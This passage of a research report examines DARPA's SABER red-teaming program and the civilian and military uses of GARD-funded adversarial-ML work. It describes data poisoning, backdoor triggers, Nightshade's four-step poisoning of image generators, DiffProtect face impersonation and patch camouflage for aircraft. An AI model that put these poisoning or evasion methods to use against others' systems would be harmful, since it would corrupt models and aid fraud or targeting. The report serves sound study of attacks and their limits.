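| 10 | Uses context | 71% | 23–28% |
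| 50 | Ignores context | 34% | 25–30% |
| 50 | Uses context | 93% | 51–62% |

Using context clearly helped, but with small changes to the image, the attack still failed on unfamiliar detectors about three times out of four. Even this result depended on favorable conditions, since all four detectors had learned from the same public dataset and the attacker knew which objects tended to appear together in the target's data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would rarely know this. The method therefore fell somewhat short of DARPA's demand for attacks that needed no knowledge of the training images. It also altered the image file, so an attacker would have to get between the camera and the model. The university suggested that malware in the vehicle's software could do this.

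After the project ended, UC Riverside (2022) wrote that the team was working on "ways to foil attacks on computer vision systems". All three papers it listed as results describe attacks. The third, on video, reported an attack that needed 73 percent fewer attempts than the best earlier methods.

The attacks have some defensive value. The experiments show that checking context stops many simple attacks, but that defenders should not rely on a basic version of the check. Cai and colleagues recommend more sophisticated models of context and frequent updates to the training data. They acknowledge that people could use their method maliciously, and say they published it to "reduce technical surprise" and encourage better defenses. The paper credits a DARPA agreement and carries a notice that DARPA had approved it for unlimited public release.

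### What SABER asked for

DARPA published the SABER solicitation on March 12, 2025. The program manager was Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian. DARPA wanted to know whether attacks that work in the laboratory would work against military AI in the field, and it said the Pentagon had no established way to find out.

The solicitation describes attacks on AI in military terms. DARPA defines an "AI attack effect" as the harm done when an attack lets an adversary manipulate an AI system's output, "degrading or denying the system operation". An "AI attack vector" is a means of causing that harm, and an "AI kill chain" is the sequence of steps, using one or more vectors, that leads to it. The military normally uses "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to destroying it, but an AI kill chain might just make a vehicle slow down.

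In one of DARPA's examples, an attacker breaks into the store of data that developers use to retrain a drone's vision model and corrupts some of it. The retrained model performs well on test ranges but badly in one environment. The break-in is a vector, the poor performance is the effect, and the whole sequence is the kill chain. The result resembles a trojan, with the environment as its trigger.

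SABER combines four kinds of method, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE:

- physical methods, which change what the sensors see, for instance with printed patches, camouflage, decoys or projected light;
- adversarial AI, which includes evasion, data poisoning and extracting information about a model;
- cyber methods, which break into computers to reach the data, the model or the sensors;
- electronic warfare, which uses electromagnetic signals to corrupt what the sensors report.

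Every attack in SABER must act on the AI. Contractors may hack into a vehicle to copy its model's weights and use them to prepare a better attack, or to change the weights so that the vehicle steers badly. They may not seize control of the steering directly, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack. SABER covers models that interpret data, such as those that recognize objects, but not generative AI.

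DARPA told prospective bidders that nobody had yet combined the four kinds of method in this way. Several contractors would develop the techniques, and a single contractor would combine them in a toolkit. A government team would use the toolkit in the exercises and add techniques of its own. The developers of existing military systems would provide the targets.

DARPA's eventual goal is a software agent that takes information about a target and recommends which attacks to use. An early notice, reproduced in GovernmentContracts' *Future Program* (2025), said the toolkit should also serve future red teams at the Pentagon and elsewhere in the US government.

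### The two exercises

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools and techniques, to give DARPA a baseline. From the second experiment on, it also uses the contractors' new methods.

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drones |
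| Target's task | Cross terrain to reach a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Make missions fail |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | From any direction |
| Planned location | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |

DARPA chose two very different targets so that methods effective on both would probably work on new systems. The solicitation did not name the ground vehicle. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's program on off-road autonomous driving. DARPA answered the rest of the question without correcting the assumption, which suggests but does not confirm that the bidder was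 right.

The solicitation promised realistic conditions, in which the red team would not receive passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. The FAQ, published later that month, was more flexible, saying that the experiments would try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and that the red team would receive general information about each target. DARPA also planned to test how stealthy the attacks were. The red team would not be able to consult the target's operators during the exercise.

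### How DARPA scores an attack

GARD measured how much accuracy a defense saved. SABER measures how much damage an attack does, and how quickly and cheaply. DARPA defines AI red team effectiveness (ARTE) as

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ sum to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the exercise. A better attack has a lower P, T or C, and so a higher ARTE.

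Suppose a vehicle normally averages 10 meters per second and an attack slows it to 6, so P is 0.6. Let T be 0.5 and C be 0.4, with a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.25 on each of the other two. ARTE is then 1 / (0.3 + 0.125 + 0.1), or about 1.9.

DARPA wanted ARTE to exceed the baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. In this example, the red team could reach the final target of about 2.7 by slowing the vehicle to 3 meters per second. It could also reach the target by leaving the vehicle's speed under attack at 6 meters per second and cutting the attack's time and cost by two-thirds. The program can therefore meet its targets without making any attack more damaging.

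For the drones, DARPA's slides define P as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate, so a more successful attack would raise P and earn a worse score. The solicitation's formula works if both figures are success rates, which is presumably what DARPA meant.

ARTE does not reward the red team for finding a weakness that the target's developers can easily fix, or for explaining how to fix it. A tester might care about both, but time and cost also matter in testing, because an attack that takes months and a lot of money to prepare is less of a threat to American troops.

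### Secrecy, awards and progress

SABER operates at up to the SECRET level, the middle of the three main US classification levels. Foreign organizations cannot take part. The lead contractors need at least three managers who are US citizens with SECRET clearances, and everyone at the exercises needs a clearance. Contractors must get DARPA's permission before they publish anything. DARPA explained that the research would probably reveal how military systems perform. That would justify secrecy whether the program aimed to protect American systems or attack foreign ones, so the secrecy is weak evidence of its purpose.

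Three awards are public:

- BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's award notice gives the date as February 1, 2026.
- Lockheed Martin received a contract worth up to $4.7 million that same month, according to the contract record HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*.
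- Kitware, a software company in New York State, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on May 4, 2026.

These awards total about $12.6 million. DARPA may have made others, and the total doesn't include any funding for the government team or the developers who supply the targets.

Kitware (2026) said it would develop "techniques to protect against advanced adversarial attacks" along with tools for evaluating AI systems. The headline about BAE likewise describes the company as helping to defend military AI. But in its solicitation, DARPA had asked contractors only for attack techniques and a toolkit to combine them. As with the Riverside project, the publicity sounds more defensive than the work DARPA requested.

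DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the first known awards came three months later. If the 24-month schedule began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the eight experiments would have taken place by December 2026. DARPA's program page lists no results from them.

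### What SABER is for

DARPA says SABER exists to test American systems. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that American troops "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure". The program's design supports this account, since the red team attacks vehicles and drones from DARPA-funded or other government projects whose developers have agreed to take part. By this report's definitions, the exercises are red teaming rather than offensive spillover.

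Two answers in the FAQ exclude defense from SABER's scope, but they seem to describe a division of labor in which SABER finds weaknesses and someone else repairs them. A bidder asked whether SABER wanted only attack methods, or vulnerability evaluation and defense as well. DARPA replied that SABER "is interested in vulnerability assessment, but is not interested in defense". The second half sounds damning if quoted alone. In another answer, DARPA said that making the targets more robust was outside SABER's scope, but that the red team would certainly share feedback with the targets' developers.

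Under this division of labor, SABER still produces little except attacks. Whether the program makes American systems safer depends on other people acting on the feedback, which the solicitation does not fund.

The second answer is harder to explain. A bidder asked whether proposals could include "means of attacking adversarial AI Enabled UAS". UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems, or drones. DARPA said that this was "certainly within scope". There are at least three ways to read the exchange:

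- "Adversarial" means "belonging to an enemy", and DARPA was willing to pay for ways to attack foreign drones.
- The bidder meant the drones in the second exercise, which the red team treats as its adversary. The answer then adds nothing to the solicitation.
- "Adversarial AI" refers to attack methods, as it does elsewhere in SABER's documents, and the bidder put the words in a confusing order.

The first is the most natural reading of the question. The third is the least likely, because the question describes the drones as the target. But DARPA's answer is a single sentence that repeats the bidder's wording, so whoever wrote it may not have thought about the difference between these readings. The solicitation also takes precedence over DARPA's websites if they disagree, and it limits the exercises to systems that the government's own projects provide. The answer is therefore weak evidence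 of a plan to attack foreign drones, but better evidence that DARPA did not mind if SABER's methods could be used that way.

The FAQ also names the organizations that DARPA hoped would take over the results: the Pentagon's office for operational testing; an Army office for simulation and training, including a branch that imitates enemy weapons in tests; and US Cyber Command. Cyber Command defends military networks and attacks foreign ones, and it could use the toolkit for either job. DARPA added that the list was incomplete and that it wanted "generic" attacks, which would work on a variety of systems.

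Together, the documents show that the testing program's sponsor could foresee offensive uses and did little to rule them out, but they do not show that anyone has used SABER's tools against a foreign system.

### What SABER took from GARD and TrojAI

SABER looks like a sequel to GARD, which tested printed patches, overhead-image recognition and attacks on several sensors at once. But SABER's solicitation mentions neither GARD nor TrojAI, and few of the connections between the programs are on record.

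The best-documented connection is the GARD-supported Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which Bastian demonstrated at the Army Cyber Institute in 2022. DARPA's slides for bidders link to ART and to Counterfit, a Microsoft tool for attacking AI systems. The links appear on a slide about gaps in the field, which says no adequate tools exist for operational red teaming. SABER's planners therefore knew about ART and apparently thought it insufficient.

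The red team probably used ART or something similar in its first experiment, since DARPA limited that experiment to existing tools and ART is one of the best known, but no public document confirms this. Even if the team did use ART, GARD would deserve only part of the credit, because IBM released ART before GARD began.

The papers that DARPA cites have even weaker ties to GARD and TrojAI. The early notice in GovernmentContracts lists four. One is the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced FGSM. Another, *Poison Frogs!* (2018), describes a poisoning attack. Tom Goldstein, one of its authors, later worked on GARD-funded poisoning research, but the paper came out before GARD. DARPA cites the other two, from 2021 and 2024, on printed patches and on stealing models. Nothing in the notice connects those two to GARD or TrojAI. The slides also cite a 2017 paper by Kevin Eykholt and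 colleagues on altering real road signs, which also predates GARD.

None of the three known SABER contractors is among TrojAI's lead contractors or the GARD participants that Intel, DARPA and Biometric Update named. The programs could still share participants, because Biometric Update named only 5 of the 15 organizations said to be joining Intel, and public announcements may omit subcontractors.

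People from the earlier programs are more likely to be on the government team. DARPA said the team might include national laboratories, university-affiliated research centers and federally funded research centers. Sandia, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute fit that description, and each tested detectors or built models for TrojAI. MITRE, which runs several federally funded centers, worked on GARD. DARPA has not published the team's membership, so any involvement by these organizations in SABER is a guess.

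The influence of GARD's and TrojAI's ideas on SABER is the hardest connection to trace. SABER's contractors face the same problem with printed patches as GARD's testers did, and they have good reason to use GARD's published results, but the basic solution is older than GARD. The only visible connection to TrojAI is that SABER's list of weaknesses includes poisoned data and backdoor triggers, which had been standard topics in the field for years.

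TMVD is a more obvious predecessor to SABER in one respect, because both programs asked for attacks that work without inside knowledge. SABER's documents do not cite TMVD's results either.

### When a red-team toolkit becomes a weapon

A printed patch used to test an American drone could also blind a foreign one. Whether a toolkit is a weapon therefore depends less on its techniques than on the target, the authority to attack, the attacker's access and how reliably the attacks work.

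The intended target is sometimes explicit. In *Defeating Cognitive Sensors* (Navy SBIR, 2019), the Navy asked small businesses to propose ways to exploit weaknesses in "an adversary's neural network-based cognitive sensing systems". These sensors, such as radar receivers, use neural networks to interpret signals and may keep learning while in use. The Navy also wanted to protect its own sensors, but the project's last phase was to put the attacks into operational Navy systems.

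SABER's solicitation has no such phase. The Navy's request shows that the US military sometimes states an offensive aim openly, so the lack of one in SABER's solicitation is some evidence that the program has none. That evidence is weak, because a classified program can have aims that its public documents leave out.

In its request, the Navy also drew on open research about defenses, citing a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. The citation shows how easily a military buyer can use a published test of defenses to justify developing attacks. It is not evidence that GARD helped the Navy, because the paper came out before GARD.

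Unlike an attack on another country, SABER's exercises are authorized, because the developers of the targets have agreed to the tests. This difference matters legally and morally, but it is not reflected in the software. A unit ordered to use SABER's toolkit on a foreign drone might not have to change any code. That would be offensive spillover from SABER, but it would be spillover from GARD or TrojAI only if the toolkit contained something those programs had produced.

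In practice, the unit would probably have more trouble getting access. SABER's red team knows where and when the target will operate, gets general information about it, and may receive a similar system to practice on. It also has four experiments to learn from its mistakes. An enemy would provide none of this. A method that works only with white-box access is valuable for testing but makes a poor weapon unless someone has captured the target or stolen its software. The "hidden-box" experiments should come closest to wartime conditions, so their results would be the best evidence of whether SABER has produced something usable as a weapon.

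Soldiers also need more reliable attacks than testers do. An attack that works once in ten attempts can reveal a serious flaw to a tester, but soldiers crossing open ground under an enemy drone need one that works nearly every time, and they need to know when it will fail. When a bidder asked how DARPA weighed new and varied attacks against repeatable ones, the agency called novelty and variety "a heavy focus" and said that repeatability would matter too, which is a sensible priority for a red team but a strange one for a weapons program.

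In other ways, SABER's requirements resemble those for a weapon. DARPA wants the toolkit to deliver its effects "reliably and rapidly" in the field, and ARTE rewards attacks that are fast and need few resources. An attack that did well in the exercises would be much closer to military use than anything in ART. Engineers would still have to adapt it to the different sensors and models of a foreign system, usually without a copy to practice on, and adapt it again whenever the enemy updated the software.

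## Who has used the research against AI systems

The best-documented users of GARD-funded research against other people's AI are artists. Glaze, a free program meant to keep image generators from copying an artist's style, has had almost seven million downloads. There is much less documentation of use by soldiers, spies and criminals, and none of it is clearly connected to GARD or TrojAI.

Several kinds of evidence can connect a program to an attack. A paper's funding statement shows that the program paid for some of the work, though usually not which part. Code that depends on a tool such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) shows that somebody used the tool, but the program may not have paid for the part they used. A citation is weaker evidence than either. Official documents can show that an organization wants to attack AI, but they rarely name the research it relies on.

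### Fawkes

Fawkes, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets people spoil face-recognition software that trains on their photos without permission. *Fawkes* (2020) credits GARD and three National Science Foundation grants in its acknowledgments.

Face-recognition software uses a feature extractor, a network that turns a photo into a list of numbers. Photos of the same person get similar lists. Fawkes adds a faint change, called a cloak, that makes the extractor give the photo numbers close to somebody else's. If Φ is the extractor, x the user's photo and x′ a photo of the other person, Fawkes looks for the cloak δ that solves

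minimize ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x′)‖, with δ too faint for people to notice

Suppose the extractor produces only two numbers. Alice's ordinary photos score about (2, 3), Ben's about (3, 2) and Carol's about (9, 8). Alice cloaks her photos to score like Carol's before posting them, so a company that collects them associates "Alice" with scores near (9, 8). When a camera later photographs Alice, her face scores (2, 3). The model identifies her as Ben because his scores are the closest match.

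Alice doesn't have to wear anything to fool the camera, because the attack happened when the company trained its model. Fawkes is therefore a form of data poisoning. It works without false labels, since every photo labeled "Alice" shows Alice.

Shan (2025), one of the developers, reports in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* that cloaking was "highly effective" against face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. It worked less well when the company's extractor differed from the one used to make the cloaks, or when the company also had uncloaked photos, a serious problem for anyone who has been posting pictures for years. The developers addressed this with a second account containing photos of someone else, altered so that their features resemble the user's. This confuses the model even if it has seen the user's real face.

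Other researchers soon looked for ways around Fawkes. *Oriole* (2021) presented an attack on it and described Fawkes as vulnerable to white-box attacks. The same year, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues pointed out a more basic weakness. People can't change a photo after a company has copied it, but the company can wait for a better model and train again, so a cloak has to work against every future model.

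### Glaze

Fawkes led directly to Glaze. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports that the fantasy artist Kim Van Deun heard about the university's work against face recognition and emailed the computer scientist Ben Zhao to ask whether something similar could protect art. Zhao's lab built Glaze in three months and released it in March 2023. *Glaze* (2023) lists GARD and the National Science Foundation among its funding sources.

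Glaze is meant to stop people from imitating an artist's style by training an image generator further on that artist's work. It first uses AI to make a copy of the artwork in a very different style. It then cloaks the original so that its features match those of the copy, which serves as x′ in the formula above. The cloaked artwork still looks like the original to people, but a generator trained on it learns the other style.

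When the team adapted Fawkes for this job, artists judged that it prevented imitation only 41 percent of the time. Glaze did much better. The team also tested whether an imitator could succeed by generating many pictures and keeping the best. In 4.3 percent of attempts, at least one of 100 pictures passed an automatic test for the artist's genre, but more than 94 percent of the artists who judged those pictures said the imitation had failed.

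In at least one recorded use outside the laboratory, the concept artist Karla Ortiz released her painting *Musa Victoriosa* under Glaze's protection. It was the first artwork published this way. Claire Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, put Glaze's downloads at 3.75 million. Zhao later reported five million after 21 months, and then almost seven million. One artist may download several versions, so these figures don't measure how many people use Glaze. They also don't measure how many cloaked pictures ended up in a training set.

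The first attempts to defeat Glaze failed. In the Glaze team's tests, neither repeatedly smoothing a cloaked picture nor using a method that imitates a style from a single image made the style copyable. Later attempts had more success. *GLEAN* (2024) describes several ways of removing cloaks, including adding noise while enlarging the picture and redrawing it with an image generator. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which they said was more resistant to such methods. GLEAN's developers then trained their own removal tool on version 2.1 and reported promising results. Training such a tool is easier because anyone can download Glaze and cloak thousands of pictures to train it on.

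### Nightshade

Glaze protects a single artist's style. Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to damage general-purpose image generators whose developers ignore requests not to use people's work. *Nightshade* (2023) also credits GARD and the National Science Foundation. An attack on the word "dog" works like this:

1. Use a clean image generator to make pictures of cats.
2. Change real photos of dogs slightly, so that their features match those of the cats.
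3. Post the photos with captions that correctly describe them as dogs.
4. Wait for a company to collect the photos and train on them. Its model begins to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

The attack needs few pictures because a generator may train on billions of images but relatively few of any one thing. In Shan's tests on the generator SD-XL, simply labeling cats as dogs had no visible effect with 500 pictures and a clear effect with 1,000. With Nightshade, 200 pictures were enough to spoil the generator's output for "dog" and related words.

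The team tested several defenses. Comparing each picture with its caption caught 89 percent of the crudely mislabeled pictures but only 47 percent of Nightshade's, and it wrongly rejected 10 percent of the good ones. Filtering out pictures that were unusually hard for the model to learn also caught 47 percent of Nightshade's, which left 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, enough for the attack to succeed.

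If a company filtered out every poisoned picture, the artists would still get what they wanted, since the company would no longer train on their work. Removing the poison and keeping the picture is a bigger threat. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) studied LightShed, a tool that estimates the change Glaze or Nightshade made to a picture and subtracts it. If LightShed works reliably, a company can train on the cleaned picture as if the artist had never protected it.

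People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and several companies discussed using it on their own copyrighted work. Zhao told an audience at an anime convention that poisoning 500 prompts would make a model produce only random pixels. But the published measurements come from models that the researchers poisoned themselves, so they don't show that artists have damaged a commercial generator. Zhao also said that Nightshade has no effect on classifiers, which makes it useless against software that recognizes military targets.

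An artist who posts a Nightshade picture is trying to corrupt a stranger's model without permission, which makes this spillover, like a protester's attack on a face-recognition system. It may still seem odd to call any of this an attack, because Shan describes the imitator as the attacker and the artist as the victim, and Nightshade won't harm a company that avoids pictures it has no permission to use.

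### DiffProtect

GARD also funded a way to make a photo of one person pass as someone else. *DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and colleagues, 2025) lists a GARD grant and an Amazon fellowship as its funding. The team came from Johns Hopkins University, the City University of Hong Kong and the chipmaker AMD. Three of them had posted an earlier version in 2023.

Unlike Fawkes, which corrupts a model's training, DiffProtect evades a model that has already been trained. It uses a diffusion autoencoder, a type of image generator that can encode a photo and rebuild it. The autoencoder stores the main features of the face in one code and fine detail in a second. DiffProtect changes only the first code, using 50 steps of projected gradient descent to move the rebuilt face's features toward those of the person it should pass for.

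This method makes small changes to features such as the person's expression or eye shape instead of adding noise. In *DiffProtect*, the earlier version, Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023) tested it on three face-recognition models. They attacked each target model with photos prepared on the other two, so the attack was black-box. The table gives the share of 1,000 celebrity photos that the target accepted as the other person.

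| Target model | Unaltered photos | Best earlier method | DiffProtect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7% | 54% | 78% |
| IR152 | 4% | 42% | 60% |
| MobileFace | 1% | 60% | 78% |

On a second collection of faces, DiffProtect succeeded 53 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 33 percent for the best earlier method. It also succeeded more often than earlier methods when the researchers blurred or compressed the photos, or used an image generator to clean them.

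These results are of limited use for judging privacy because they measure only how often the altered photo matched the other person. A photo could match both people, and a company searching for the real person would then still find it.

The team also tried DiffProtect on Face++, a commercial service that scores how likely two photos are to show the same person. The altered photos got average scores of 63 and 58 percent on the two collections. Biometric Update's *A new kind of digital camouflage emerges from DARPA AI research* reported that commercial services misidentified the photos "with high confidence", which is hard to reconcile with those averages. Whether a score of 63 counts as a match depends on the threshold the customer has chosen. Unless Face++ had agreed to the test, the test was a minor and harmless case of spillover.

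Evidence of adoption is harder to find for DiffProtect than for Glaze. Biometric Update says that DiffProtect is too slow for ordinary consumers, although a faster version halves the computing time. In a user study, about 80 percent of participants preferred its pictures to those from other privacy tools. The clearest examples of its use so far come from researchers trying to outperform it. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with DiffProtect on two sample photos. Face++ gave DiffProtect's versions scores of 74 and 59, and the new method's versions 83 and 74.

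### Hiding aircraft with ART

The clearest military use of GARD-supported software comes from Australia, a US ally. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) wanted to hide aircraft from surveillance systems and missiles that use computer vision. They worked at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, where Wise was a student. Ordinary camouflage is impractical for something as large and mobile as an aircraft, and Wise and Plested thought earlier adversarial patches were too garish for any military to use.

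Wise and Plested started with ART's code for Robust DPatch, one of the attacks in GARD's Armory tests. The original code changes a patch to increase the detector's error. They added a second step that brings the patch's colors closer to those of the part of the aircraft it covers, and their program alternated between the two steps. The final run took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

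Without a patch, the detector's average precision for aircraft was nearly 100 percent. A plain white patch lowered it to 69 percent, the original Robust DPatch to 7.3 percent, and the new patch to 6.7 percent. The new patch was about a third less conspicuous than the original by the researchers' measure of visible color difference.

The test was very easy for the attacker. It involved five photographs, each with its own patch, and the same public detector used to design the patches. Nobody printed a patch or put one on an aircraft. GARD's testers got a much weaker effect from Robust DPatch on simulated overhead images.

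The paper shows that a student could use ART to build an attack with a stated military purpose, and the new code is public. It does not show that the attack depended on GARD, because it is unclear whether GARD paid for the Robust DPatch module. The experiment was also not spillover, because the researchers attacked a copy of a public model on their own computers.

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) had already proposed patches that hide military aircraft from automatic detection. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unrestricted patterns hid vehicles well but practical ones worked less well. Changing the vehicle's shape as well as its pattern recovered most of the lost effectiveness.

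Two papers from June 2026 describe designs closer to ordinary camouflage. *VFACamou* describes patterned clothing meant to hide soldiers from both drones' software and human observers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* builds patterns from patches of a few fixed colors, as real camouflage does. It presents such patterns as a possible capability for friendly forces, a threat if enemies use them, and a tool for testing one's own detectors. All this shows military interest in the kind of attack GARD studied, but a shared subject is not evidence that the researchers used GARD's work.

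### The US Army's "Counter AI" and other American efforts

In August 2024, US Army officials announced an initiative called Counter AI together with Break AI, an initiative for testing the Army's own models. Breaking Defense's *Break and counter* (2024) called Counter AI "more of a defensive initiative", although its name suggests a plan to attack enemy AI. Jennifer Swanson, the Army official in charge of data and software, said it was meant to keep the Army's platforms and algorithms secure.

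Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI* quotes more of Swanson's remarks, including that "it's also about how we counter what the adversary has". This could mean fooling the software in an enemy drone or shooting the drone down. Swanson said the Army would keep some of the work secret so that adversaries would not learn how it planned to counter them. Neither article mentions GARD or TrojAI, and no known public document links Counter AI to either program.

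Other public Army statements are more plainly about defense. At the same event, an official said the Army had identified about 30 kinds of risk or attack and 60 ways to limit them. In March 2026, the Army asked companies for help protecting its AI from poisoned data and manipulated inputs, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* introduces a doctrine note on how the service should use AI and the risks.

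The strongest official link between GARD and the military is still DARPA's transfer of tools to the Pentagon's AI office to protect American systems. TMVD and SABER show that DARPA also funds new attacks, but not that anyone has used them against an enemy. If an American unit or intelligence agency has secretly adapted ART, it has probably left no public trace.

The US military also has its own sources of research on adversarial attacks. *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (Chen, 2022) reports that the US Army Research Laboratory took part in a 2019 project that put adversarial stickers on vehicles. Common detectors then failed to identify the vehicles in cities and forests. GARD was not due to start until that December, so the Army's interest in such attacks did not depend on it.

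### China's "counter-AI warfare"

The Chinese military is more open about wanting to attack enemy AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that targets an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among the methods.

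The troops seem to practice more traditional deception. In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, a commander set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected the decoys as targets, and its artillery revealed its position by firing at them. That side lost more than half of its firing units. The decoys fooled AI, but an inflatable gun can also fool a human observer, and making one doesn't require gradient-based methods.

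Defense One mentions GARD and TrojAI only as programs that could help the United States defend itself. It also describes Chinese software for testing AI, such as RealAI's RealSafe, which automatically generates inputs to fool a model, and argues that such tools give their users practice in attacking an opponent's algorithms. ART gives its users the same practice, but RealSafe offers a Chinese unit a domestic alternative to it.

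Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, wrote the best-known Chinese paper on the subject in English. Chen follows the steps by which a military finds, tracks and strikes a target, and looks for points where an adversarial example could enter. The main entry point is the sensors. A pattern on a building's surface might fool the first model that processes it, and the mistake would then spread to the software that plans the strike.

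To estimate the effect, Chen ran a wargame in which one side's F-35s attacked the other's airfield. In the first version, the attackers' reconnaissance aircraft could detect the airfield perfectly. In the second, Chen assumed that adversarial patterns reduced the chance of detection to a random value between 10 and 90 percent of normal. Finding the target then took 358 seconds instead of 1, aircraft losses rose from zero to four, and the attackers gave up.

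Chen chose how much harder the airfield would be to detect, and the game calculated the consequences. The experiment used no adversarial example, so it did not need GARD's attack code or TrojAI's models. The result suggests that such an attack would matter if it worked, but is not evidence that it would work.

Chen's account of earlier military research names the US Army Research Laboratory but neither program. The laboratory supported a 2018 study with Britain's Ministry of Defence and also took part in the sticker project. The account also describes a 2021 experiment in which Haifeng Li and colleagues altered radar images so that a network mistook tanks for other objects. Open American research therefore reached a Chinese defense institute, but the traceable route was through the Army's laboratory.

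Chen's later work is about protection. *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection* (Chen and Chu, 2023) and *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024) deal with weaknesses in software that finds objects from the air. Chen and Chu both worked at a research center for China's aviation industry, which has its own aircraft sensors to protect.

People in other militaries have also read Chen's paper. Singh (2025), a retired air marshal, cites it in *Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms*, published in an Indian air power journal. Singh suggests making enemies distrust their own AI, since a single successful deception would make them hesitate every time afterward. Singh took a list of attack methods, including FGSM, from a computer-vision company's blog, so an officer can learn what attacks exist without any contact with a DARPA program.

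### Criminal use

DiffProtect is probably the product that would interest criminals most, because a photo that passes as somebody else could help with identity fraud. Its code is public. Biometric Update reports that the researchers say such tools are not designed to hide criminals, but that does not limit how people use them. DiffProtect is slow, but that matters less to a fraudster who needs one good picture than to someone protecting a whole album.

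None of the papers and articles above describes a crime committed with GARD's or TrojAI's products. This is only weak evidence that no such crime has happened, because these sources cover research and defense rather than crime.

### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases by how well public evidence connects GARD or TrojAI to an attack on somebody else's AI.

| Rank | Case | Link to the programs | Evidence of an attack |
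|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Glaze | GARD funding | Artists publish cloaked work |
| 2 | Nightshade | GARD funding | Many downloads, tests on the team's own models |
| 3 | Fawkes | GARD funding | Tests on three commercial services |
| 4 | DiffProtect | GARD funding | Tests on a commercial service |
| 5 | Australian aircraft patches | Uses ART, which GARD partly funded | Digital tests on a public model |
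| 6 | US Army's Counter AI | None public | None public, aims unclear |
| 7 | Chinese counter-AI warfare | None public | Decoys in exercises |
| 8 | Crime | None known | None known |

Glaze ranks first because a named artist has used it in public. Nightshade is more aggressive and may have spread just as widely among the people who wanted it, but the evidence for its use is mainly download figures. The order of the last three is debatable. China has said much more than the US Army about attacking enemy AI, but Counter AI ranks slightly higher because an American unit would have easier access to the programs' researchers and unpublished work.

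The table has no separate case for TrojAI. This may be partly because its public models are of little use in an attack, while artists can apply Glaze to any picture. Anyone who planted a trojan in a stranger's model would also want to keep it secret, whereas Zhao's laboratory wants AI companies to know that Nightshade exists.

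## Whether laboratory attacks work in the field

Many attacks that succeed in the laboratory fail on real equipment. Printed patterns have fooled consumer drones at short range and made a detector less effective from 40 to 60 meters overhead, but most of the patterns researchers tested on commercial cars had no effect. Poisoning a language model takes fewer documents than researchers used to think, though the attacker still has to get them into the training data.

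### The chain of hurdles

Suppose an army wants to hide its trucks from an enemy drone that uses AI to find vehicles. The army rarely has a copy of the drone's model, so it designs a pattern against a substitute and hopes that the pattern also fools the real one. The printed pattern has to work from whatever distance and angle the drone flies at, in whatever light and weather. The drone may also carry radar, which a printed pattern doesn't fool. The enemy may have retrained the model since the army last learned anything about it, and a person watching the video may spot trucks that the model misses.

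DARPA based its red-teaming program, SABER, on this problem. In the solicitation, DARPA complained that most earlier researchers had "pristine control" of a model's inputs and full access to its weights, and had not considered how an attacker would get either. It treated their results as an upper bound on how well attacks could work, and said it was an open question whether attacks would reach that bound in practice.

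An attack that depends on several steps can be unlikely to succeed even if no single step looks very difficult. In an invented example, the army has a 0.6 chance of learning enough about the drone's model to build a good substitute, a 0.5 chance that the pattern transfers, and a 0.4 chance that it works in the conditions on the day. If the three are independent, the attack has a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12 chance of success, or about one in eight. If the army also had to fool a second sensor, and could do so half the time, the chance would fall to 0.06.

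The hurdles are probably not independent, however. The correct calculation uses the chance of passing each one given that the attacker has passed the ones before it:

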